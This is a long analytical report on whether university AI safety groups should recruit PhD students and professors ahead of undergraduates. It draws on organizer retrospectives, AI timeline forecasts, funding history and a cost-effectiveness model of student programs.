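# The case for recruiting graduate students and faculty into university AI safety groups

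## What university AI safety groups do and whom they recruit

A university AI safety group is a student-run organization that teaches AI safety (the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm), supports research on it, and directs members to jobs and fellowships in the field. Harvard, MIT, Georgia Tech and dozens of other universities have one. People in the field call this work field-building, meaning that it aims to increase the number and quality of people working on AI safety. Groups have tended to start with undergraduates, who are easier to involve than graduate students. Some organizers now argue that technical groups should first recruit PhD students, other skilled researchers and professors, because they could contribute sooner.

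### A year in a group

At the start of the academic year, organizers advertise in department newsletters, take a table at the club fair, and promise free food. At the University of British Columbia (UBC), where two final-year undergraduates started a group in 2024, the newsletters worked best by far, according to Lucy and Josh's *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*. Two club fairs added about 100 names but took a long time and often missed the most promising people. Mailing lists also let organizers choose their audience, so a group that wants doctoral students can write only to them. Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative got its best return from lists chosen by major and degree level, according to Yixiong and Parv's *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*.

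Most members enter through an introductory fellowship, which is a reading and discussion course of about six to ten weeks rather than a paid post. Students meet weekly in small cohorts, each with a facilitator who leads the discussion. According to MIT AI Alignment's *Get Involved*, the MIT course lasts eight weeks. Sections of about ten meet over dinner with two facilitators, with no homework. They discuss how fast AI is developing, the evidence that AI systems can pursue goals their developers did not intend, the technical and political responses, and careers. The UBC group spent roughly the first hour of each meeting on silent reading and the second on discussion. It received 58 applications for its first round and accepted 32 people. The second round, in the new year, received 26 applications.

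Fellows who stay in a group move on to upskilling, or training in the machine learning and research skills that safety work requires. Many groups use the exercises of ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator. At UBC, 15 students worked through them for four hours every Thursday evening over seven weeks, under a computer science PhD student who had already done safety research. MIT's group helps run an intensive version outside term, and every semester it holds a weekend retreat with its Harvard counterpart. Full members get office space and computing power. Groups usually offer something for policy students too, such as a reading group at UBC and a separate eight-week course at Harvard.

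Research is harder for groups to offer, because beginners need a mentor and few campuses have one who knows the field. For a long time, Georgia Tech's group could not find a professor with an active interest, and it only recently began pairing faculty mentors with experienced student organizers who manage the projects. *AI safety university organizing*, a 2024 guide that pools the opinions of organizers from 13 groups, describes the results of in-house research as mixed at best. Those organizers generally preferred to refer members to outside programs and spend their own time on what only a local group can do.

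SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, is one of the two programs that matter most here. It is part-time and remote, and pairs participants with a mentor for a three-month project that typically takes 5 to 20 hours a week. SPAR's call for spring 2026 listed more than 130 projects, open to anyone from undergraduates to working professionals, with no research experience required. Student groups at Berkeley, Georgia Tech and Stanford organized SPAR in its early rounds. The nonprofit Kairos (2026) now runs it and received 6,000 applications for the latest round, up from 2,400 six months before. It expected to accept well over 500 people, or roughly one applicant in ten.

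MATS is a full-time research fellowship that also began as a part-time project of Stanford students. Fellows spend twelve weeks in Berkeley, in London or online, and most carry out an independent project with a mentor from a company, institute or nonprofit in the field (MATS 2026). About three quarters then continue for another six to twelve months. Fellows starting in January 2027 will receive a $19,200 stipend and free housing. MATS reports that 75% of those who attended before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. For students who started in a campus reading group, MATS is often the last step before a research job.

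### Growth and money

In early 2022, about 16 university groups ran substantial AI safety activities, most of them inside clubs for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. By that November there were about 30. *AI safety university organizing* put the number at about 70 in 2024, and a Kairos job notice, *Head of Groups* (2026), put it at nearly 100 worldwide. Not all counts measure the same thing. For example, Kairos was supporting 65 organizers at 51 universities in 11 countries in autumn 2025, but those figures exclude groups it did not support. The AI Safety Seeding Initiative, which Jason Chin and Thomas Rodskog launched in July 2026 to find founders for new groups, found that only 37 of the top 100 US universities had one.

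Most of the money has come from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. Its largest grants went to the oldest and best-known groups. Good Ventures' *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* (2024) records a grant of $1,170,000 in October 2024 for the operating costs of Harvard's AI Safety Student Team (AISST) and MIT AI Alignment (MAIA), on top of support from the previous December. MAIA now has more than 300 active members. A new group has a much smaller budget. The group at UBC spent most of its budget on dinners at 10 to 13 Canadian dollars a head.

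In July 2025 Open Philanthropy closed its program for university groups and handed the funding of most of them to Kairos. Coefficient Giving has since given Kairos $50 million for two years, and Kairos has set aside $9.5 million for the groups over two years. The money reaches them mainly through the Pathfinder Fellowship, which gives student organizers a mentor and a budget for expenses such as computing and pizza. Both undergraduate and graduate groups qualify, and Kairos' *Start an AI safety group with the Pathfinder Fellowship* offers graduate students a stipend for time spent organizing. Kairos provides most of the support that groups receive, so its opinion about whom they should recruit is unusually influential.

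### The people within reach

People at a university differ widely in how near they are to doing independent research, in which they choose the question and carry out the work without close supervision.

| Career stage | Typical skills | Freedom to change topic | Time to independent safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-year undergraduate | Some programming, rarely any machine learning or research | Almost complete, with years of study left | Three years or more |
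| Final-year undergraduate | Machine learning courses, perhaps a project in a lab | High, but only until a job or graduate place is settled | One to three years |
| Master's student | Advanced courses, perhaps a thesis | High before the thesis begins, low after | One to two years |
| PhD student | Designs experiments and writes papers | Depends on the advisor and on the grant that pays the salary | Months in a neighbouring field, longer for a beginner |
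| Postdoc | Works independently, with a publication record | Limited by a short contract and the need for papers in an established line | Months |
| Professor | Runs a laboratory, wins grants, supervises | Wide in principle, above all with tenure, but existing grants and students pull the other way | Months, though with little time for hands-on work |

These times are rough estimates, and organizers give figures for only a few of them. Yixiong and Parv estimate that a good first-year student needs at least two years to gain enough technical skill for industry, whereas most graduate students only need to refocus their research. A University of Chicago organizer, commenting on their post, estimated that a complete beginner needs three years or more to get a job at an organization that does good research, even if a first project in the student group saves about a year. SPAR typically expects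 its mentors to have the research experience of a late PhD student or a MATS fellow, which is a fair measure of when a person can direct other people's work.

MATS's intake also suggests that a doctorate is only one way into AI safety research. The program takes undergraduates with strong research potential alongside doctoral students and senior engineers. *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, published by MATS, reports that 35% of applicants to the ninth cohort were at bachelor's level, 36% at master's and 28% at doctoral. Replying to the comment from Chicago, one Georgia Tech organizer was uneasy about using "undergrad" as a label because individuals differ so much. A second-year student who has already published may be closer to useful work than a doctoral student in an unrelated field.

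Most people, though, become less free to change fields as they gain skill. A first-year student can switch to AI safety immediately but has little to contribute. A postdoc could do good work within months, but switching may weaken their application for the next job.

### The recommendation and its reasons

The recommendation applies to groups whose main purpose is technical research. These groups should offer additional organizing time and program places to PhD students, other skilled researchers and professors before undergraduates, who would take longer to contribute. *The short timelines strategy for AI safety university groups*, an advice post from early 2025, sets the horizon at two to three years. Groups can still run introductory fellowships and accept gifted undergraduates.

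Organizers sometimes defend a weaker claim, that groups neglect graduate students and faculty. *AI safety university organizing* states with confidence that most large groups do too little to reach faculty, and describes graduate students as important but hard to attract. A group can accept all of this, do some faculty outreach, and still fill its fellowship with first-years. The stronger claim, that graduate students and faculty should come ahead of undergraduates, requires a comparison between them as well as evidence of neglect, because organizers have few hours and time spent on professors who never reply could have gone to students who would have come.

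Three reasons support the strong claim. The simplest is readiness. People who can already design an experiment and write up the result need less training, and this would be true even if advanced AI were fifty years away.

Urgency depends on timelines, estimates of how long it will be until AI can do most human intellectual work, including AI safety research. If that time is short, a student who needs four years of preparation may be ready too late to make a difference. Thomas Woodside made this argument as early as June 2022, in a comment on *Is the time crunch for AI Safety Movement Building now?* (2022). He wrote that if artificial general intelligence were five years off, he would expect recruiting undergraduates "to not matter at all", and added that talking to existing machine learning researchers would have a different timescale.

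Another reason to recruit professors is their influence on other people's work. They choose doctoral students, apply for grants, teach courses and supervise projects that student groups cannot supervise themselves. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, points out that an academic can spend most of the week on research and still train dozens of students, though one who cares little for mentoring will not develop much talent. Professors can also help in smaller ways. An organizer at the University of Buenos Aires credited a faculty member who emailed students on the group's behalf and vouched for it.

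These reasons favor different people. Late PhD students and postdocs are readier to do the research because they still run experiments daily, while professors have more influence but may no longer run experiments themselves. Professors' influence through new students is also slow when the work is urgent, since a doctoral student who starts this autumn may not graduate for five years. A professor can have an effect much sooner by moving existing students and money to safety questions.

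### The case for a long undergraduate pipeline

The rival aim is to introduce as many promising students as possible to AI safety and, over several years, help the best of them into whatever work suits them. Mukobi's *The Tree of Life* (2022) set this out as the plan for a new group at Stanford. Organizers would write to the whole campus, invite everyone to an introductory session with free food and books, and send anyone interested to a reading group. Many would leave at that point, as they should. The rest would become core members and receive regular individual advice, weekly working sessions, and help until they found a job. As alumni, they would return to mentor newer members. The group departed from significant parts of the plan in its first year, but the reasoning has lasted.

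Wide recruiting rests on the belief that many talented students would work on AI safety if someone told them about it. If a few people do far more than the rest, a wide search will find more of those few. Besides researchers, the field needs people for policy, security, operations and new organizations, and it may have room for many more of them by the time a first-year student graduates. Each student takes little of an organizer's time. Mukobi estimated that an organizer with ten hours a week could lead two reading groups of eight, hold five half-hour conversations and run an event. First-years have often not yet chosen a career, and Yixiong and Parv note that one who joins may help run the group for years.

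The Chicago organizer also argues that student groups should plan for advanced AI being at least five years away, even if they think a shorter timeline quite likely, because they have much more leverage in the longer case. In the shorter case, the organizer says, the students most serious about having an effect tend to drop out and start work, as three at Chicago had done.

Kairos, by contrast, has recently defended early-career recruitment by arguing that it produces results quickly. When it began in 2024, it thought the most promising people in its programs would take one to three years to have an impact, so it considered redirecting much of its effort. It now estimates five to nine months and is expanding its support for university groups as a result. The estimate covers only the people it rates highest, perhaps the top 30% in Pathfinder and the top 10% in SPAR, and not all of them are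 undergraduates. Kairos attributes the change mainly to a stronger sense of urgency, with more people now leaving university or a well-paid job to start safety work immediately.

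## The argument from time, and a model that tests it

In January 2025, organizers of university AI safety groups met in Berkeley for three days at OASIS 4.0, one of a series of workshops for people who run such groups. One participant wrote up the ideas in *The short timelines strategy for AI safety university groups*, which sets out the argument from urgency in full. It has four steps:

1. AI that could do 99% of today's fully remote jobs may be only a few years away.
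2. Once it exists, human safety researchers will be largely obsolete. If humans still control the AI systems, those systems will do the research.
3. Field-building therefore has a deadline, and a recruit who becomes useful after it comes too late.
4. Groups should give priority to graduate students and skilled researchers who could have a real effect within two to three years.

The evidence for a near deadline came from two forecasters. In November 2023, Ajeya Cotra's median estimate for the 99% milestone was 13 years. In January 2025, she wrote that AI was improving almost twice as fast as she had expected on tasks that take human experts several hours. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the milestone a 50% chance by the end of 2027 and 66% by the end of 2030. He had also given it a 19% chance of happening in 2025, which it did not. The post's window of two to three years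 closes between early 2027 and early 2028, so a group adopting the strategy today needs a new estimate.

The advice for organizers is to send relevant papers to graduate students with suitable skills and invite them to programs. They can first send professors funding opportunities, then invite them to speak, and later hold faculty panels and follow up with each panelist. If a professor ignores emails, an organizer can go to office hours. Training should be selective, and gatherings should be small.

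The plan still includes undergraduates, but often in a different role. The author suggests that technically skilled students who could not contribute to technical safety within three years should turn to AI governance, which has even less foundational material to learn. They can test themselves by answering a government's request for public comment, ideally on one to three narrow questions and perhaps with a professor supervising. Groups should also look for graduate students in policy. Partly because timelines could turn out longer than expected, the author also wants groups to prepare successors, which is hard to do without some younger members.

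The calculation also includes organizers' own time. The author observes that organizers have often had the most impactful careers to come out of these groups, and advises them not to give up full-time research to do more organizing. One commenter regretted much of the time they spent founding a college AI safety club, because their direct work had achieved significantly more.

### Are undergraduates really slower?

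Another commenter disputed the comparison between graduate students and undergraduates. In the commenter's view, newcomers to the field have frequently done some of its strongest research, and undergraduates will often be the better prospects over a two-year period. The author did not defend the original ranking and called this encouraging, since undergraduates are easier to involve.

The commenter named no examples. The success of newcomers does not by itself favor undergraduates, because a doctoral student in computer vision may have no experience in AI safety either. Their success does cast doubt on the need for long preparation, as does the post author's view that people can reach the frontier of technical AI safety faster than that of an established field such as physics. If training takes one year rather than four, an undergraduate's freedom to change plans may matter more than a doctoral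 student's head start.

### How the Center for AI Safety counted research

In July 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, gave numerical estimates for some of these questions. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* compares four programs by how much research each would add per dollar. The estimates are more than three years old and rest largely on judgment. They are useful now for making explicit what would have to be true for one kind of recruit to be worth more than another.

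The unit is the quality-adjusted research year, or QARY. One QARY is a year of full-time work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability for the machine learning field and at peak productivity. The topic must be as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, which aims to make models resist inputs designed to fool them. For each participant in a program, the modelers calculate:

QARYs = E × A × ∫₀⁶⁰ h(t) · r(t) · p(t) · d(t) · s(t) dt

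E is the weight for the person's type of job, and A is ability. The integral runs over 60 years. At each time t, h is the amount of research the person does, r the relevance of the topic, p productivity compared with the person's peak, d the time discount, and s the probability of still working in AI. The modelers calculate the total with and without the program, and the difference is the program's benefit.

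The model's simplest example has ten undergraduates and a budget of $200,000. Each student has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, and would then work from year 2 to year 60. The program leads those who become scientists to work on adversarial robustness instead of something irrelevant to safety. Ignoring discounts, each student adds an expected 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs. The ten together add 11.6 QARYs, or 58 QARYs per $1 million.

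The model's results depend heavily on its job weights. An hour of a scientist's work counts as 1, a professor's as 10, and an engineer's or PhD student's as 0.1. After graduation, the PhD student's expected weight rises to about 0.67, an average over the chances of becoming a scientist, a professor or an engineer. A 5% chance of becoming a professor would account for 0.5 of that 0.67.

These weights are in tension with the claim that graduate students are valuable because they can contribute at once, since most of a doctoral student's value in the model comes after the degree. A student who starts a five-year PhD now would finish in about 2031, too late on the timelines that motivate the recommendation. The weights favor students near the end of a doctorate and, most of all, people who already have research posts.

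The model discounts research by 20% a year, so a year of research starting next year is worth 0.8 of one starting now. The main reason is the advantage of joining a research subfield early, rather than the chance that advanced AI will arrive soon. New subfields often grow exponentially at first, and a person who joins a field of three can influence its direction far more than one who joins a field of 300. The modelers thought that if mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal workings of neural networks, had begun a year earlier, it might have 20% more researchers. They found even 30% plausible, and noted that short AI timelines would raise the discount rate. They also acknowledged the opposite view, that the most useful safety work needs more advanced models and better concepts, which would make later research more valuable.

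### What produces the results

The modelers ran the same calculation for events at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The table gives the cost-effectiveness of six programs before and after adjusting for three factors that depend on time: lower productivity early in a career, the chance of leaving AI, and the annual discount.

| Program | Main participants | Cost | QARYs per $1M before time adjustments | QARYs per $1M after | Reduction |
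|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship | High school students | $9,000,000 | 340 | 4.7 | About 70-fold |
| Summer course in machine learning safety | Undergraduates | $330,000 | 1,000 | 19 | About 50-fold |
| Research stipends | Undergraduates | $50,000 | 18,000 | 340 | About 50-fold |
| University student group | Undergraduates and PhD students | $350,000 | 2,800 | 140 | About 20-fold |
| Conference workshop | Researchers, including professors | $110,000 | 47,000 | 3,300 | About 14-fold |
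| Conference social | Researchers, including professors | $5,200 | 394,000 | 29,000 | About 14-fold |

The student group is a composite of expensive, high-engagement groups like those at Harvard, MIT and Stanford. It loses less than the undergraduate programs because some of its members are PhD students, who will produce research sooner. The modelers also rated those PhD students at about 1.5 times average ability, compared with roughly 1 for the undergraduates. This is the model's clearest support for recruiting graduate students.

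Even after the time adjustments, the stipends score more than twice as high as the group, down from more than six times as high before. The stipends went to undergraduates who already had a connection to a research opportunity, and the modelers thought such students much more likely to become researchers. In the model, choosing undergraduates well mattered more than having older members. The student group ranks first among the four student programs only at very high discount rates, and it ties for last at very low rates.

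The two conference events did far better than any student program. Timing explains little of their lead, though the lead looks like strong evidence for approaching professors. The social's final score is about 85 times the stipends', and the time adjustments account for less than a factor of four of that. Most of the difference comes from cost. The social cost about $15 per attendee, and the modelers counted roughly anyone who stayed for more than five minutes. Many attendees were professors, each with a weight of 10. The modelers assumed that attendees' later research would become slightly more relevant, by about 0.05 on a scale where adversarial robustness is 1.

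The result comes from applying that small shift to hundreds of careers. If the real shift were a hundredth of the assumed one, the social would score about 290, below the stipends. A campus group also has no cheap way to bring several hundred machine learning researchers together. The modelers expected socials to scale much less well than workshops.

They also did not compare a group of graduate students with a group of undergraduates, which is the choice organizers face. When they varied their assumptions about jobs and costs, most results changed little. The main exception was the student group, whose score depended heavily on how much a current PhD student's work is worth compared with a scientist's.

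### Where the numbers came from

The modelers described most of their inputs as first guesses made after a moment's thought, which they then adjusted for consistency and to reconcile the views of CAIS staff with those of people who ran programs. They wanted the results to support decisions rather than settle them. Their framework counts only technical research, so it doesn't address whether students should go into governance.

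One reader asked how the modelers had estimated differences in ability, which inputs came from program data rather than CAIS's own opinions, and whether CAIS had changed its spending because of the results. Another found that every ability setting in the published code was equal to one, although the write-up gave some researchers ten times average ability.

The social drew similar questions. A reader who reran the code found an average benefit of about half a QARY per attendee, and thought that surprisingly large for a social event. The modelers, asked about the assumed shifts in topic, said that people with direct experience of the events had estimated what participants worked on before and after. Nobody had surveyed the participants. The lack of survey data is a serious gap because the relevance of a research topic can plausibly change a program's final score a thousandfold, and the gap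 is largest for the professional events.

### A break-even example

A simpler calculation, which is an illustration and not a result from CAIS, isolates the effect of delay. Suppose that a graduate student could start useful safety research now and an undergraduate could start d years later. They are equally able, require the same effort from the group, and have equally long careers once they start. If research loses a fraction r of its value each year, the undergraduate must be 1/(1 − r)^d times as likely as the graduate student to be persuaded to do the research, not just to join the group, for recruiting each to be equally worthwhile.

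| Undergraduate's delay | At 10% a year | At 20% a year | At 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.2 times | 1.6 times | 2.0 times |
| 3 years | 1.4 times | 2.0 times | 2.9 times |
| 8 years | 2.3 times | 6.0 times | 17 times |

Georgia Tech's organizers think a first-year student needs at least two years to become employable, and a student halfway through college would take about eight years to finish a PhD. At CAIS's rate of 20%, a delay of two or three years is not a great handicap, and easier recruitment could make up for it. Undergraduates have fewer commitments, so an organizer might well find them twice as easy to win over. If they must first complete a doctorate, they would have to be much easier to recruit than that, and few groups could expect them to be.

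A hard deadline makes the undergraduate's later start matter more. If human research stops mattering after five years, an undergraduate who starts three years after a graduate student contributes two years of work instead of five. To match the graduate student's expected contribution, the undergraduate must be 2.5 times as likely to be persuaded, or about 3.6 times with the 20% discount as well. If the deadline is three years, the undergraduate contributes nothing, however easy they are to persuade.

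Assuming equal ability may understate the case for graduate students, because they have passed a selective admissions process, which should raise their average. But an exceptional undergraduate who could start within a year faces a required ratio of only 1.25 at the 20% rate, and a doctoral student whose grant allows no change of topic may never start.

### How long the window is

Forecasters disagree about when AI will transform the world, but those with long timelines and those with short ones have both moved their dates closer. According to Toby Ord's *Broad timelines*, people with long timelines once expected it to take more than 30 years and now expect 10 to 20, while people with short timelines now expect two to five. A first-year student has enough time to train if it takes ten years, but may not if it takes two.

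The milestones also differ. Ord, a philosopher, asks when AI could take over from humanity if its goals were wrong, or could double the pace of technological progress. *The short timelines strategy for AI safety university groups* uses the automation of 99% of remote jobs. Ord thinks such a precise test can distract, because people may keep the last 1% of jobs for reasons such as legal responsibility. Neither milestone marks when human safety research stops being useful. That could happen before AI can do 99% of remote jobs, since AI might master machine learning research well before law or teaching, or later, if people still have to judge which results to trust.

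Even people known for short timelines think long ones are possible. *Broad timelines* points out that Kokotajlo's 80% range for one set of capabilities runs from 2027 to beyond 2050. His forecast implies a 28% chance that transformative AI arrives during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next and 13% during the one after, which leaves 24% for later dates. Ord concludes that people should plan for a wide spread of dates and keep some slow projects going. A book with a one-in-five chance of appearing too late still has 80% of its expected value. By the same reasoning, recruiting a first-year student who may be too late to contribute still has some value, though less than if they were sure to be in time.

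A commenter on Ord's essay accepted the wide spread of possible timelines but still thought most people should concentrate on the near term. The commenter put the chance of fully automated AI research at 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. They argued that early scenarios are more dangerous and more neglected, and that work aimed at them usually remains useful if AI takes longer.

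Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, agrees in part. Outreach to college students looks much less valuable if full automation of AI research comes in 2027 than if it comes in 2035 or 2045. Later dates give a movement time to grow, because researchers can train other researchers. The note therefore suggests that people who can do direct work now focus on early scenarios, and that funders focus on somewhat later ones. A student group falls between the two, since it does work now to produce researchers later. The University of Chicago organizer who favored planning for at least five years, in a comment on Yixiong and Parv's post, admitted to thinking short timelines much less likely than most organizers do, and suspected that this influenced the argument.

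A group can also allow for both cases at once. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that human research will matter for either three more years or twenty, with equal probability. An undergraduate who needs three years of training would then do 8.5 years of useful work on average, against 11.5 for a graduate student who starts now. Without discounting, the undergraduate need be only 1.35 times as likely as the graduate student to be won over for the two to be equally worth recruiting. With CAIS's 20% discount, the undergraduate must be about three times as likely.

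## What organizers report from their own groups

Organizers at Harvard, MIT, Georgia Tech and a few other universities have published accounts of whom they recruited and the results. Their groups have recruited graduate students and also had them teach. The evidence that graduate students make good teachers is stronger than the evidence that groups should recruit them first.

### Harvard and MIT in 2022

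Students founded the Harvard AI Safety Team (HAIST), now called AISST, in 2022 to encourage Harvard undergraduates to pursue careers in technical AI safety. By autumn it was recruiting more widely, advertising with MAIA to advanced computer science and mathematics classes, undergraduate majors and graduate programs. Organizers also asked well-connected students to message their friends. They presented AI alignment more as an interesting technical problem than as an ethical cause.

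More than 230 people applied to the introductory fellowship that term, according to *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* (2022). About 130 enrolled in 13 weekly sections, and about 60 were still attending when the organizers wrote the update. Those 60 included undergraduates, graduate students and postdocs, but the organizers didn't say how many of each, so the figures can't show whether doctoral students were more likely to stay.

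The facilitators were unusually well qualified. All but one had done research on their section's topic. Most were PhD students, and some of the others had PhDs or worked as full-time researchers. The organizers thought this improved the discussions and gave the program credibility. Few groups could do the same, because the Boston area has far more people with these qualifications than most places, and more than a dozen organizers were each putting in over ten hours a week.

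An organizer from the University of Southern California (USC), whose group had nobody with that much research experience, asked in a comment whether to start a research program anyway. A Harvard and MIT organizer advised against it, replying that students get little from projects they devise themselves and that a badly mentored project can put them off AI safety altogether. The organizer added that training in machine learning seemed almost as valuable and much easier to do well. The USC group later found experienced researchers. AI Safety USC's *Curriculums* describes a reading group, led by graduate students and a professor, that aims to publish at leading conferences.

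In the same reply, the organizer described Harvard and MIT's research program, which paired 20 undergraduate and graduate students with mentors. The organizer guessed that six to ten projects were under way, that almost none of the participants had done research before, and that most of the value lay in building their skills. The exceptions were a few projects in which the student in effect assisted a mentor with existing full-time work. When pitching some of the other projects, the organizer had warned students that the results would probably not help with alignment. This fits the view that beginners contribute little at first, but the program had only begun in late October, and it included graduate students too.

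The organizers said one of their mistakes was focusing too much on introductory programs at the expense of experienced members, meaning people who already knew the subject and wanted to go further, whatever their degree. MAIA held no advanced meetings until late in the term. At Harvard, most full members were too busy for the research program, and few could lead introductory sections because PhD students and professionals already led nearly all of them. That left them with a weekly meeting and a retreat. One MIT group, with about eight active participants reading papers on the science of deep learning, kept experienced members involved and produced research ideas, but it attracted fewer newcomers than the organizers had hoped.

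The retrospective therefore supports using graduate students, especially as facilitators and mentors, but it does not argue for prioritizing them over undergraduates. Neither group seems to have concluded since then that it should. AISST's later announcement, *Summer AI Safety Intro Fellowships in Boston and Online*, describes the Harvard group as made up of undergraduate and graduate students. For its autumn 2026 fellowship, MIT AI Alignment gave preference to both undergraduates and graduate students at MIT, and especially encouraged people with machine learning experience to apply.

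Talk of short timelines can also discourage undergraduates from becoming graduate students. *Are we cooked?* (edwardf8, 2026), by a Carnegie Mellon student who attended the two groups' joint workshop in March 2026, describes unexpected pushback against a plan to go into academia from other attendees, who doubted it would have enough impact in time.

### Georgia Tech chooses two audiences

Georgia Tech's organizers received over 160 applications for their introductory fellowship in the 2024-25 academic year and filled 16 cohorts of six to eight students. Yixiong and Parv estimate that fewer than 20% of fellows became engaged members, although more than 90% of organizers and engaged members had come through the fellowship. Because so much effort went to people who later drifted away, the organizers decided to focus on first-year undergraduates and graduate students.

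Some organizers argued that a group should use the year's first club fair to recruit many first-years into a cheap introductory program, because first-years are still choosing a direction. They also argued that graduate students are better qualified and more reliable, are more likely to matter if timelines are short, and will apply for the jobs a group sends them. This implies that undergraduates in the middle years are the worst prospects. Yixiong and Parv complain that it is hard to get students' time without promising them something, usually a lot of money after graduation.

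The organizers' plan for 2025-26 shifted the group's focus toward graduate students. The group would advertise less to undergraduates and rely on its reputation to attract the best of them. It would give graduate students priority in some existing programs and perhaps hold hackathons and workshops only for them. It would also tell senior researchers about relevant grants. The organizers said timelines were part of the reason and that they did not consider undergraduates unimportant.

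The organizers also expected that new undergraduates would soon pick up technical skills elsewhere. That is a good reason to teach less machine learning, but a weaker reason to recruit fewer undergraduates, because students who can learn machine learning elsewhere may still never hear the case for AI safety.

The University of Chicago student organizer who defended planning for longer timelines, and who posts as zroe1, disagreed about where a campus group is most useful. According to zroe1, SPAR was becoming so competitive that an impressive first-year with no research experience had a fairly low chance of getting in, but a university group could give that student a first project. Chicago had done this successfully with experienced organizers as research managers, and the outside mentors had needed to give only a little time.

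Two organizers from Georgia Tech replied. One agreed that a first research experience was valuable but wanted to reserve it for the best people, who would learn most in a highly competent team. The other doubted that many students needed it, because fewer than 5% of the new undergraduates who volunteered for research with the group had no previous exposure to technical research. This organizer thought a first published paper on AI safety would do more to help students move toward full-time work.

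The 5% figure covers only students who came forward. Students without experience, whom zroe1 wants to reach, may have assumed that a call for researchers wasn't meant for them. Still, if the figure is typical, the undergraduates who join a technical group are more experienced than people usually assume when comparing them with PhD students.

### Georgia Tech a year later

Khire, yix and colleagues published the follow-up, *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026*, in July 2026. They called 2025-2026 an outlier year, with more than 15 members placed in AI safety roles. They also counted applications and acceptances by degree level, which student groups rarely publish. The percentages below are calculated from their counts for the technical fellowship.

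| Applicants | Accepted, autumn 2025 | Rate | Accepted, spring 2026 | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates | 18 of 67 | 27% | 38 of 50 | 76% |
| Master's students | 18 of 34 | 53% | 22 of 29 | 76% |
| PhD students | 9 of 20 | 45% | 6 of 6 | 100% |
| Non-students | 13 of 29 | 45% | 2 of 3 | 67% |
| All | 58 of 150 | 39% | 68 of 88 | 77% |

In autumn, when places were short, undergraduates were about half as likely to get in as master's students. A promise to give graduate students priority could explain the gap, but so could stronger applications from graduate students. The organizers don't say whether they considered degree level.

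The policy fellowship's admissions figures make a fixed preference for one degree level less likely. That autumn it accepted 5 of 19 undergraduates (26%), 5 of 29 master's students (17%) and 3 of 8 PhD students. In spring, the technical fellowship received far fewer applications and accepted undergraduates and master's students at the same rate.

Even after the change of plan, undergraduates were the largest group in the fellowship, filling 56 of the year's 126 technical places. Master's students filled 40 and PhD students 15. Applications from PhD students fell from 20 in autumn to 6 in spring, a much steeper drop than among undergraduates. Half of the autumn fellows took part online, so some of the graduate students may have had little contact with the campus.

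Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative ran a reading group for graduate students on empirical research. About eight people came on average, five of them regularly, and it led to one research project. That is a small turnout for a large technical university, consistent with the poll finding that graduate students are hard to attract. The reading group may still have been a good use of time, because it takes few resources to run and the organizers had trouble producing research in other ways. They had assigned other fellowship graduates to six projects and mentored the teams themselves, but expected only two to yield anything publishable, both late. Of about 40 people who joined the group's training cohorts, which offered mentoring only on request, two still work with the group.

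The approach to professors went better. Organizers met individually with about eight professors they had not worked with before. Several projects followed, including a collaboration with Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, and interpretability work on AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins. More than six faculty members promised to contribute to a research center for AI safety, and the dean of the College of Computing approved it. The group also got a dedicated conference room for free.

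Two years earlier, the same group could not find a professor with an active interest, so this is the best evidence from any group that approaching faculty can work quickly. But the commitments to the center are still only verbal, and the organizers say that Georgia Tech lacks faculty who work on AI safety problems, which leaves students with no obvious next step after the fellowship.

The organizers report 15 member placements, including MATS, a fellowship at Anthropic, the evaluation organization METR and the Georgia House of Representatives. They do not break the placements down by degree level, so readers cannot tell from the total which audience was most worth recruiting.

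The organizers also don't say when each person joined. At least one placement did not result from the new plan, because Parv, now chief of staff at METR, was already helping to lead the group when it announced the change. Another member, Glenn, first met the organizers when they asked to hear about his research. He is now on an extension at MATS and starting an organization. His case supports recruiting people who already do research, whatever degree they are taking.

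Khire and colleagues have also dropped degree level from their group's general advice. They now tell other organizers to find a few exceptional people in the introductory fellowship, which they still consider their most valuable program, and to invest heavily in them through individual meetings. They look for signs of promise such as impressive achievements in a person's own field, clear strategic thinking and reliability. They report that almost everyone who went on to a competitive fellowship or seems likely to stay in AI safety showed an interest early on.

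### Berkeley and British Columbia

In spring 2023, the Berkeley AI Safety Initiative for Students ran its own version of SPAR, in which 12 researchers supervised 38 participants. *Supervised Program for Alignment Research* (2023), the group's account of the program, suggests that graduate students who have exciting project ideas and are willing to give guidance could mentor teams of undergraduates. MATS usually reserved that role for established researchers. Berkeley's student organizers do not appear to have published any advice to recruit graduate students before undergraduates.

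If this works, one doctoral student can help several undergraduates become useful sooner, and a group gains most by recruiting both. The undergraduates can't be complete beginners, though. Most of the Berkeley projects required strong experience in deep learning or reinforcement learning, and successful applicants tended to have done machine learning research already. Mentors accepted 17 of 34 applicants from Berkeley and 21 of 62 from elsewhere, but they received the Berkeley applications first.

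Two UC Berkeley professors, statistician Will Fithian and philosopher Wes Holliday, organize Berkeley AI Risk, a community of faculty and students from across the university. In spring 2026, they and a statistics PhD student ran a weekly graduate reading group on interpretability. Participants could earn course credit by attending regularly and completing a group project, according to UC Berkeley's *AI Interpretability* (2026). Few student groups can offer credit without a professor's help, and it may attract doctoral students with little spare time more than a free dinner would.

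Graduate students can also recruit each other. In *Community Building for Graduate Students*, a PhD student in logic and philosophy of science at the University of California, Irvine, recommends that graduate students approach their research colleagues rather than the general student population. The student had organized groups as an undergraduate in London.

Lucy and Josh, who started the group at the University of British Columbia, found few professors who shared their concerns and no significant AI safety organization in the city. They went to networking events held by AI research groups, used personal connections and wrote to a few professors with a public record of interest in AI safety. They found all of this difficult and admit they had little time for it.

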